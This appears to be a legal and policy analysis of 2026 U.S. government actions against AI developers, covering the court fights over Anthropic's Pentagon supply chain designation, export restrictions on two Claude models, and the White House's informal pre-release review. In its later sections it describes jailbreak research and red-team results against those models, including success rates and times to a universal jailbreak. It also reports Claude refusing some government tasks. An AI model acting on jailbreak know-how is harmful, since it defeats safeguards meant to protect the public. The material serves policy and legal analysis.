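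To prove its account, the government would have had to show that the bypass gave users, or was about to give them, abilities they could not get from other models. Anthropic's later test on eight other models is good evidence against this, though only for the flaws in the Amazon research. The government would also have had to show that hostile users had the technique or were likely to find it within days. If only Amazon, Anthropic and a few officials knew it, a short delay was much safer.

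The government has not published evidence on either point, though it could have shown classified evidence to a judge in private. If it had shown a judge only what is public, Anthropic would probably have won on the lack of prior notice, because a general reference to national security is not enough under *Hesai*. The government would probably have won on that issue if it had shown credible classified evidence that the bypass exposed much more dangerous abilities, because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about how quickly they must respond to a serious threat.

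Officials could have made the order easier to defend, with little delay, by sending Anthropic the Amazon research and a short written explanation at 1 p.m. The afternoon's calls might then have counted as an adequate hearing in an emergency.

The jailbreak is a much weaker argument for suspending Mythos 5 without notice. That model already had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, so a way around Fable 5's filters did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. The government would have needed separate evidence that one of those partners was about to misuse it or pass on access.

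## What did the courts decide when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon?

Anthropic won in San Francisco and lost in Washington when it challenged the Pentagon, and the judges disagreed about whether officials should have heard the company before acting. This earlier dispute is the closest court-tested example of urgent federal action against an AI developer. Unlike the June export order, the Pentagon's action restricted what the military and its contractors could buy and use, and the public kept access to Claude throughout.

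### From contract talks to a ban

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would have treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

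Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and he called the decision "final". He added that no business working with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", although the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

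Officials wrote the justification afterwards. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, finished a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4.

### Why there were two courts

Hegseth sent a letter under each of two statutes, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems without warning the supplier. He must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

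The other was 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which agencies across the government can use. An agency head must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before making a decision. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may "temporarily delay" notice, but must provide notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem. Hegseth made that urgency finding on March 3, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

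Under FASCSA, a supplier has 60 days after notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the action. Anthropic therefore had to split its challenge. On March 9 it petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the FASCSA exclusion and sued in the federal district court in San Francisco over the § 3252 designation and the two social media orders. No court had interpreted either statute, and the government was not known to have designated an American company before, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

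Anthropic had better access to the courts against the Pentagon than it would have had against an export order. In San Francisco it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and in Washington it could file a petition that Congress had created specifically for challenging this kind of action.

### The early rulings

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled first, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On March 26, she issued a preliminary injunction against all three measures before her but delayed its effect until April 2. The Pentagon could still lawfully switch to other AI suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay.

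The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the case continued. The three judges did not consider who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost revenue from the government later. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on May 19.

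That reasoning would carry less weight in a challenge to an order like the one in June, which cut off ordinary customers and did not concern what the military buys. The time courts take would still be a problem. Lin acted fast for a federal court, but her injunction took effect 24 days after Anthropic sued, and Lutnick's export order lasted only 18 days.

### The San Francisco judgment

On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

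On due process, Lin first found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest. Officials had labeled it an adversary of the United States, and it had lost the right to compete for federal work. The company estimated that the measures, if left in place, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin then found no reason why the Pentagon could not have given advance notice.

Lin's strongest point was that Michael's main worry rested on a factual mistake, which Anthropic could readily have cleared up if anyone had told it what the concern was. Michael feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. Anthropic showed that once it has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model, or see what the military asks. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud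 companies have tested it. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim during the case.

The government argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that this risk was not urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, because the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket. The chance to ask for reconsideration afterwards did not fix this, since officials may rely on later process only if they had a strong reason to act first. She accepted that the Pentagon may often use § 3252 lawfully without warning, for example against a foreign supplier with no due process rights, but Anthropic was a domestic company that did a lot of business with the federal government.

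Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and the government could then defend itself by proving that it would have taken them anyway. The government's best argument was that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years, but the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected its contract terms. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years while giving the company high security clearances. The most damaging evidence was Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

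A developer could bring the same constitutional claim against an export order, though Anthropic would have had a harder time proving it against the June order. Officials were already hostile to Anthropic, but they were responding to a specific security finding from Amazon, and the reported text of Lutnick's letter does not mention Anthropic's opinions.

The designation also failed under § 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that he had considered any, and the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees did not discuss them either. The risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations assign it to the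 under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had acted ultra vires, holding that the company's passing references to procurement statutes and Congress's spending power did not prove it. That claim concerned the President's constitutional powers, so her ruling offers little guidance on how a court would apply the stricter ultra vires test for export controls. Anthropic's victory depended on other claims that were easier to prove, some of which ECRA would have barred.

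Lin canceled the designation and made the injunction permanent. She also refused to give the government even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She went further than the D.C. Circuit had in *Hesai* because the designation of Anthropic was wrong in substance as well as procedure.

### The D.C. Circuit decision

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji Esquel* ruling on export controls, wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

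Congress defined the risk more broadly in FASCSA than in § 3252. The FASCSA definition covers "any person", not only an adversary, who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited the definition to people with bad motives. The majority disagreed and held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but considered them irrelevant.

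The government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. Katsas also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same dispute, because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

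In his summary of the ruling, Katsas briefly addressed due process, saying that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, 91 days after Anthropic received the notice. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic then filed a second petition against the new decision. The court combined the two petitions.

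The majority also rejected the speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic fit the statute. She argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She had already called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May argument and asked whether officials had considered anything less intrusive,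 as MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Judges Appear Split on Anthropic Case* reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary incorrectly says she found that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition.

### Where the courts really disagree on due process

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | § 3252 designation and the two social media orders | FASCSA exclusion |
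| Notice the statute requires | None to the supplier | Before the decision, unless an urgent need justifies delay |
| Was it urgent? | The government showed no urgency | The Pentagon could lawfully act at once |
| Was later process enough? | No, without a strong reason for acting first | Yes, because it was prompt and fair |
| Would earlier notice have helped? | Yes, Anthropic could have corrected a mistake | No, Hegseth would have decided the same way |
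| Result | Designation canceled | Exclusion remains |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. A hearing is most useful when the parties dispute the fact that decides the case. Under § 3252, that fact was whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage its product, and the Pentagon had misunderstood what the company was able to do. Under the majority's reading of FASCSA, the decisive fact was that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which the company admits. Anthropic could still have argued that a narrower measure would be enough, but it had fewer errors to correct.

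The courts were also reviewing different measures. The President's order and Hegseth's post had no agency process before or after them, whereas the Pentagon reconsidered the FASCSA exclusion. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

The disagreement over urgency is harder to explain, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, over the same dispute. Lin's view is more convincing. The Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and a department that can wait that long to stop using a product can usually take a week to hear from its maker. The government's best answer is that it needed to keep Claude out of new contracts immediately, but it could have paused those contracts while it heard from Anthropic.

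The courts also differ on whether a lack of notice can be excused because notice would have made no difference. Lin followed *Hesai* and refused to assume that the company's answer would have been useless. Five weeks after *Hesai*, the majority in Anthropic's case excused the procedural shortfalls as harmless, finding that earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes that quotation from Anthropic's petition. The judges very likely considered *Hesai*, since Anthropic had sent them a letter about a new legal authority the day after that ruling.

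The two D.C. Circuit rulings may be consistent, because Anthropic, unlike Hesai, eventually got to respond, and the Pentagon did not change its decision. But this is weak evidence of what officials would have decided if they had heard from Anthropic first. Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, and by June he was defending it in two courts.

The government's victory still offers some help to a developer facing an emergency restriction, because the majority relied on the Pentagon's prompt explanation and the fair chance it gave Anthropic to respond. Anthropic is not known to have received any formal reconsideration of the June export order, so it could have argued that Lutnick's letter and the talks fell short of what the Pentagon had provided. That argument might have failed, because the judges found that the Pentagon had done enough but did not set a minimum.

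### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). It argues that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to any government contractor, and that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower meaning.

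The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the full court rehears very few cases, but a split panel and an apparent conflict with *Hesai* improve Anthropic's chances.

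In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction has been on hold at both sides' request while they waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The August judgment has since replaced that injunction. There had been no further action in the California case by about mid-October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a civil judgment, so its deadline would have been October 26. It is unclear whether the government appealed.

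For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It cannot enforce the § 3252 designation or stop contractors from using Claude in their other business. Other federal agencies may buy Claude.

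## What can be challenged when the restriction is a request?

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because Hegseth had signed two designations. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI had nothing comparable to show a judge, so anyone challenging the request would first have had to prove that the government had done something a court can review.

### The June 2 order and its unpublished framework

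President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary review of new models. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed that threshold. Officials also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

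The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", and it sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, like many reports, counts the 30 days back from public release instead.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, such as the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later.

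On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the framework.

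Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access and log who uses the model.

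### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case came before the framework was finished. On June 26, the company released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

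The public had never had access to GPT-5.6, so this was a limit on a release and not an emergency restriction on a deployed system. But officials can make the same kind of request about a model people already use. If Anthropic had agreed to withdraw Fable 5 during the 1 p.m. call on June 12, its customers would still have lost the model, and there would have been no letter to challenge.

### Why a court may have nothing to review

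The APA generally lets people challenge only "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court said an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and that decision settles someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

The request to OpenAI probably fails the second condition, because OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. It may also fail the first, since the two sides were still discussing the wider release.

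Courts sometimes disregard an official label. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the Environmental Protection Agency had described its guidance on air pollution monitoring as nonbinding, but the D.C. Circuit reviewed it because officials were treating it as binding. A developer could make the same argument if officials never allow the release of a covered model without a review. The developer would need evidence of how officials apply the framework, and only the companies that agreed to take part have it.

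The White House's role is another difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA. Some of his advisers' offices are not agencies either. This objection would be weaker today because, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the Commerce Department now manages the reviews.

A request is easier to challenge than an export order in one respect. The government has not said it made its request to OpenAI under ECRA, so that Act's exemption from APA review may not apply. If the government claimed the exemption in court, it would have to explain how a voluntary request was an exercise of export control power.

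Suing over the executive order itself looks even less promising. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed several states' challenge to presidential directives on mail-in ballots. Otto (2026) reported in *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* that the disputed sections required nothing of "anyone outside the executive branch". Trump's AI order likewise instructs only officials, and it disclaims creating any right enforceable in court.

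A plaintiff who got past these obstacles would still lack a record of the government's reasons and evidence. The government issued no public order to OpenAI, so a judge might have only emails and the participants' memories of their calls.

### Who would sue?

OpenAI had the clearest injury but little reason to sue. It expected to launch within weeks, and a lawsuit would have antagonized officials who could also delay its next model. A source cited in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A commentator quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* asked who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring such cases.

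Customers have a weaker claim than Legion had in June. Legion lost a product it was already entitled to use, whereas most people waiting for GPT-5.6 had no right to it yet. A better plaintiff might be a security company that had to wait while a rival got early access. It would have to show that officials, not OpenAI, had left it out. Who made that decision is unclear, because OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation, while Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described the users as government-approved.

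Any such case would probably outlast the restriction. But a plaintiff could use the mootness exception for short-lived disputes more easily than Legion could, because a government review under the framework lasts at most 30 days and the leading developers go through one with each major model.

### When does pressure become coercion?

The First Amendment can apply to government pressure even when officials have not issued an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the books.

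The commission argued that it had only given advice, because it had no power to punish anyone. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, observing that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats". The justices also objected that the commission's standards were vague and that publishers got no notice or hearing before it listed their books. A developer could make similar complaints about an unpublished framework that leaves its main terms undefined.

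*Bantam Books* also makes it easier to find a plaintiff. The distributor who had received the notices did not sue, but four publishers did. The Court let them, partly because a distributor often loses too little money to bother defending a publisher's books.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the justices unanimously confirmed that officials may persuade but not coerce. The National Rifle Association said that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court allowed the case to proceed. It said a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, people could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It treated four factors as useful guides:

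| Factor | What is known about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Officials' words and tone | Officials have not published their request |
| Their power over the company | Commerce had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks earlier, on disputed authority |
| How the company understood them | Altman called the limit bad news, but OpenAI also described it as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government |
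| Any mention of consequences | None is known, though everyone in the industry had seen what happened to Anthropic |

A plaintiff must also show that the pressure caused its injury. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and the users could not show that officials were likely to cause further harm. Causation is easier to show for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request.

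Whether the request was aimed at speech is a much harder question. Vullo allegedly wanted to hurt the NRA because of its views on guns. As far as is known, officials were worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer systems. Courts also have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. The claim would be much stronger if officials demanded that a model change its political answers before they approved its release. The Center for American Progress says such demands are easy to imagine, but it gives no example.

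The coercion cases don't apply well to a release limit, even if OpenAI felt it had no choice. A developer could argue instead that officials used a threat to avoid the notice and hearing that an order would require. It would have to prove that it had not really consented, which is hard after agreeing publicly. Even if it won, it could probably get only an injunction, because the Supreme Court has been very reluctant to allow damages suits against federal officials for violating the Constitution.

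### Licensing or cooperation?

Critics say the United States now licenses advanced AI models in practice. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites Altman's statement, the July 8 approval and the "implicit threat" of the June export order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also describes the arrangement as licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market group that usually disagrees with Conner's side about regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

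The administration calls the arrangement voluntary and says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST. It can point to the order's disclaimer and to the companies' agreement in August. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also reads the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns that the order will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs Trump's AI task force, defended the lack of fixed rules, telling Curi that a static set could have unintended consequences.

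The critics describe what happened with GPT-5.6 more accurately. OpenAI had planned an open launch, delayed it at the government's request, and went ahead the day after the administration agreed. Curi's sources say the reviews have since continued with top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Less is known about what happens to a developer that refuses. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections but might face legal and financial retaliation. No developer is known to have tried this since June 12. Anthropic's experience that day supports the critics, although officials were responding to a reported flaw in one model, not enforcing a general review.

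An actual licensing system might give developers more protection. If BIS intends to deny an export license, it must give the applicant written reasons and 20 days to respond. Neither the executive order nor anything reported about the framework offers a developer as much.

### Can a developer contest being covered?

A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but the order provides no appeal from the NSA director's answer. Because the tests are classified and officials share the results only "as appropriate", a company might not learn why its model passed the threshold. The unpublished framework could contain a dispute procedure, though nobody has reported one. It is unclear what happens if the 30 days end while the two sides still disagree.

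The formal remedy is to decline the review. Because the review can be declined, being covered has no legal consequences by itself, so a court would probably not hear an appeal against the NSA's decision that a system is covered. A court might hear one if Commerce used the decision as grounds for an export control.

Some smaller and open-model companies have the opposite complaint. They told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, and they have no known way to insist on a review.

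### The lawsuit over the framework's text

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal agencies for the framework, its legal authority and the names of participating companies. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, filed a declaration in support.

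The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of October 30 withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index:

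- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and privileges for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- On legal authority, the government identified only a draft executive order from May.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists.

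Parts of this refusal look vulnerable. The national security exemption protects only properly classified records, but in August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The privilege for internal deliberations generally does not protect a final policy, and officials had already shown this one to outside companies. The government has a better argument for withholding the customer lists. No court is known to have ruled on any of these exemptions by early December.

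The 28 messages could be more useful to a future plaintiff than the framework. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI's limited release. If the messages show officials approving or rejecting particular customers, they would be evidence that the government was making decisions and not just offering advice.

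## Who decides that the danger has passed?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided both that the two Claude models were dangerous and when the danger had passed. He ended the June 12 order with two letters to Anthropic and never said publicly what test the models had to pass. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that US officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. That promise did not specify what Anthropic had to do or who would check it.

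### The two letters

Lutnick addressed the June 26 letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer. Brown had met with him in the days before, while Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", meaning the risks that they would reach the wrong users. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees.

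Semafor reported that the exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". His other requirements stayed in effect "until further notice" (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

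The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if Lutnick was relying on who the users were. Officials had complained that Anthropic gave Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved American institutions addresses that complaint. Such a list does little for a public product like Fable 5, which depends on its filters.

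On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. He recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes these commitments.

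In the letter's final paragraph, reproduced in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce reserves the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Lutnick did not define either condition, and he promised no notice, hearing or appeal before a new restriction. The paragraph would have helped Legion, the customer that sued, argue that its case was not moot, because Commerce had expressly kept the option of doing the same thing again.

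Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 got it back immediately. Anthropic announced on June 30 that it had restored the model to a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The June 12 order no longer prevented Anthropic from serving those partners, so the remaining limit was informal, and a foreign partner still waiting in July had no order to challenge.

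### What officials tested and what they published

In a post on X, Lutnick based the withdrawal on how the department's export control bureau, BIS, had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He added that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. He mentioned "alignment across the U.S. Government" but did not name the agencies he had consulted.

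According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler attributed such assessments to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, so it is unclear how much of this evaluation BIS carried out itself. Neither body has published its findings on Fable 5.

Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's favorable view of the old and new safeguards, although Spencer Fane and others repeat it as if CAISI had announced it. That view alone cannot explain why Lutnick lifted the order, because the old safeguards were already in place when he imposed it. Either officials had overestimated the danger, or they wanted something more, such as a fix for the technique Amazon had reported or a say over future models.

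The department also has not published the Amazon research, the names of the approved organizations or the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that some analysts are concerned that the process behind the reversal was opaque.

### The questions from Congress

While the models were still offline, four House members had asked Lutnick what would lead him to rescind the license requirement or restore public access, how long that decision would take, and who in the administration would make it. In the same June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They wanted answers by June 26, the day Lutnick signed his first letter to Brown. His letter showed who was deciding but did not include the criteria.

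Commerce is not known to have replied. The members had offered to receive a briefing or hold a classified roundtable, so Commerce may have answered privately. Kessler's July testimony came closest to a public answer, but he gave no criteria for lifting a restriction. He pointed to the June 2 executive order as the current framework, and that order deals with models before their release.

On August 3, five senators asked for much the same information in a letter that Senator Schiff's office published. They wanted the criteria for "imposing, narrowing, or lifting" restrictions and an explanation of how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability. They requested an unclassified response within 30 days. No response to their letter is publicly known either.

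### What a test can prove

Testers can show that a known jailbreak no longer works, but they cannot rule out others, because they can try only some of the practically unlimited number of prompts that users could write.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes Anthropic's new system as blocking jailbreak attempts with high accuracy, but the company's figure of over 99% covers only the technique in the Amazon report. A small failure rate still matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in the rare failures, the model may give information but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also analyzes patterns of misuse afterwards, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

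More testing helps, up to a point. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts, over more than 1,700 hours, had failed to produce a universal jailbreak of its defenses. By a common statistical rule, if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*, which here is about 1 in 66,000.

But the rule works only if future attackers behave like the testers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in February the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, developed a stronger method of attack. Anthropic's January result was a poor guide to what attackers could do with that method. An official who relies on a test therefore needs to know when to repeat it.

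AISI's work on Fable 5 was less reassuring than CAISI's reported view. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (testers who act as attackers), wrote on June 9 that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. The team obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days of work it sometimes obtained several malicious steps in a row.

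The two institutes could both be right, since experts can bypass safeguards within days even when those safeguards are much stronger than the ones on other models. AISI's findings are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's view on June 30 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. Anthropic may already have blocked what AISI found, but its announcement includes no separate result for those findings.

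AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in newer models, compared with minutes in earlier ones, according to Computer Weekly. In April 2026 they needed six hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, CNAS reports, and the government is not known to have restricted that model. Reddie argues that developers cannot build a model that nobody can jailbreak, which leaves officials to decide how much vulnerability they will accept.

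### Where to set the threshold

Officials could set a minimum time that it must take a skilled team to break a model. That time would be fairly easy to measure, but it reflects the attacker's effort, not the damage that follows. A better threshold would also account for what the attacker gains.

Suppose *p* is the chance that lifting a restriction leads to an attack in the next month, *H* is the harm that attack would add, and *L* is the loss from keeping the restriction for that month. Keeping it is worthwhile only if *p* × *H* is greater than *L*. If the added harm would be 100 times the loss, any chance above 1% justifies waiting. But *H* should include only harm that the attacker could not have done anyway. If other public models would help the attacker just as much, *H* is close to zero, and even a very likely attack does not justify the restriction.

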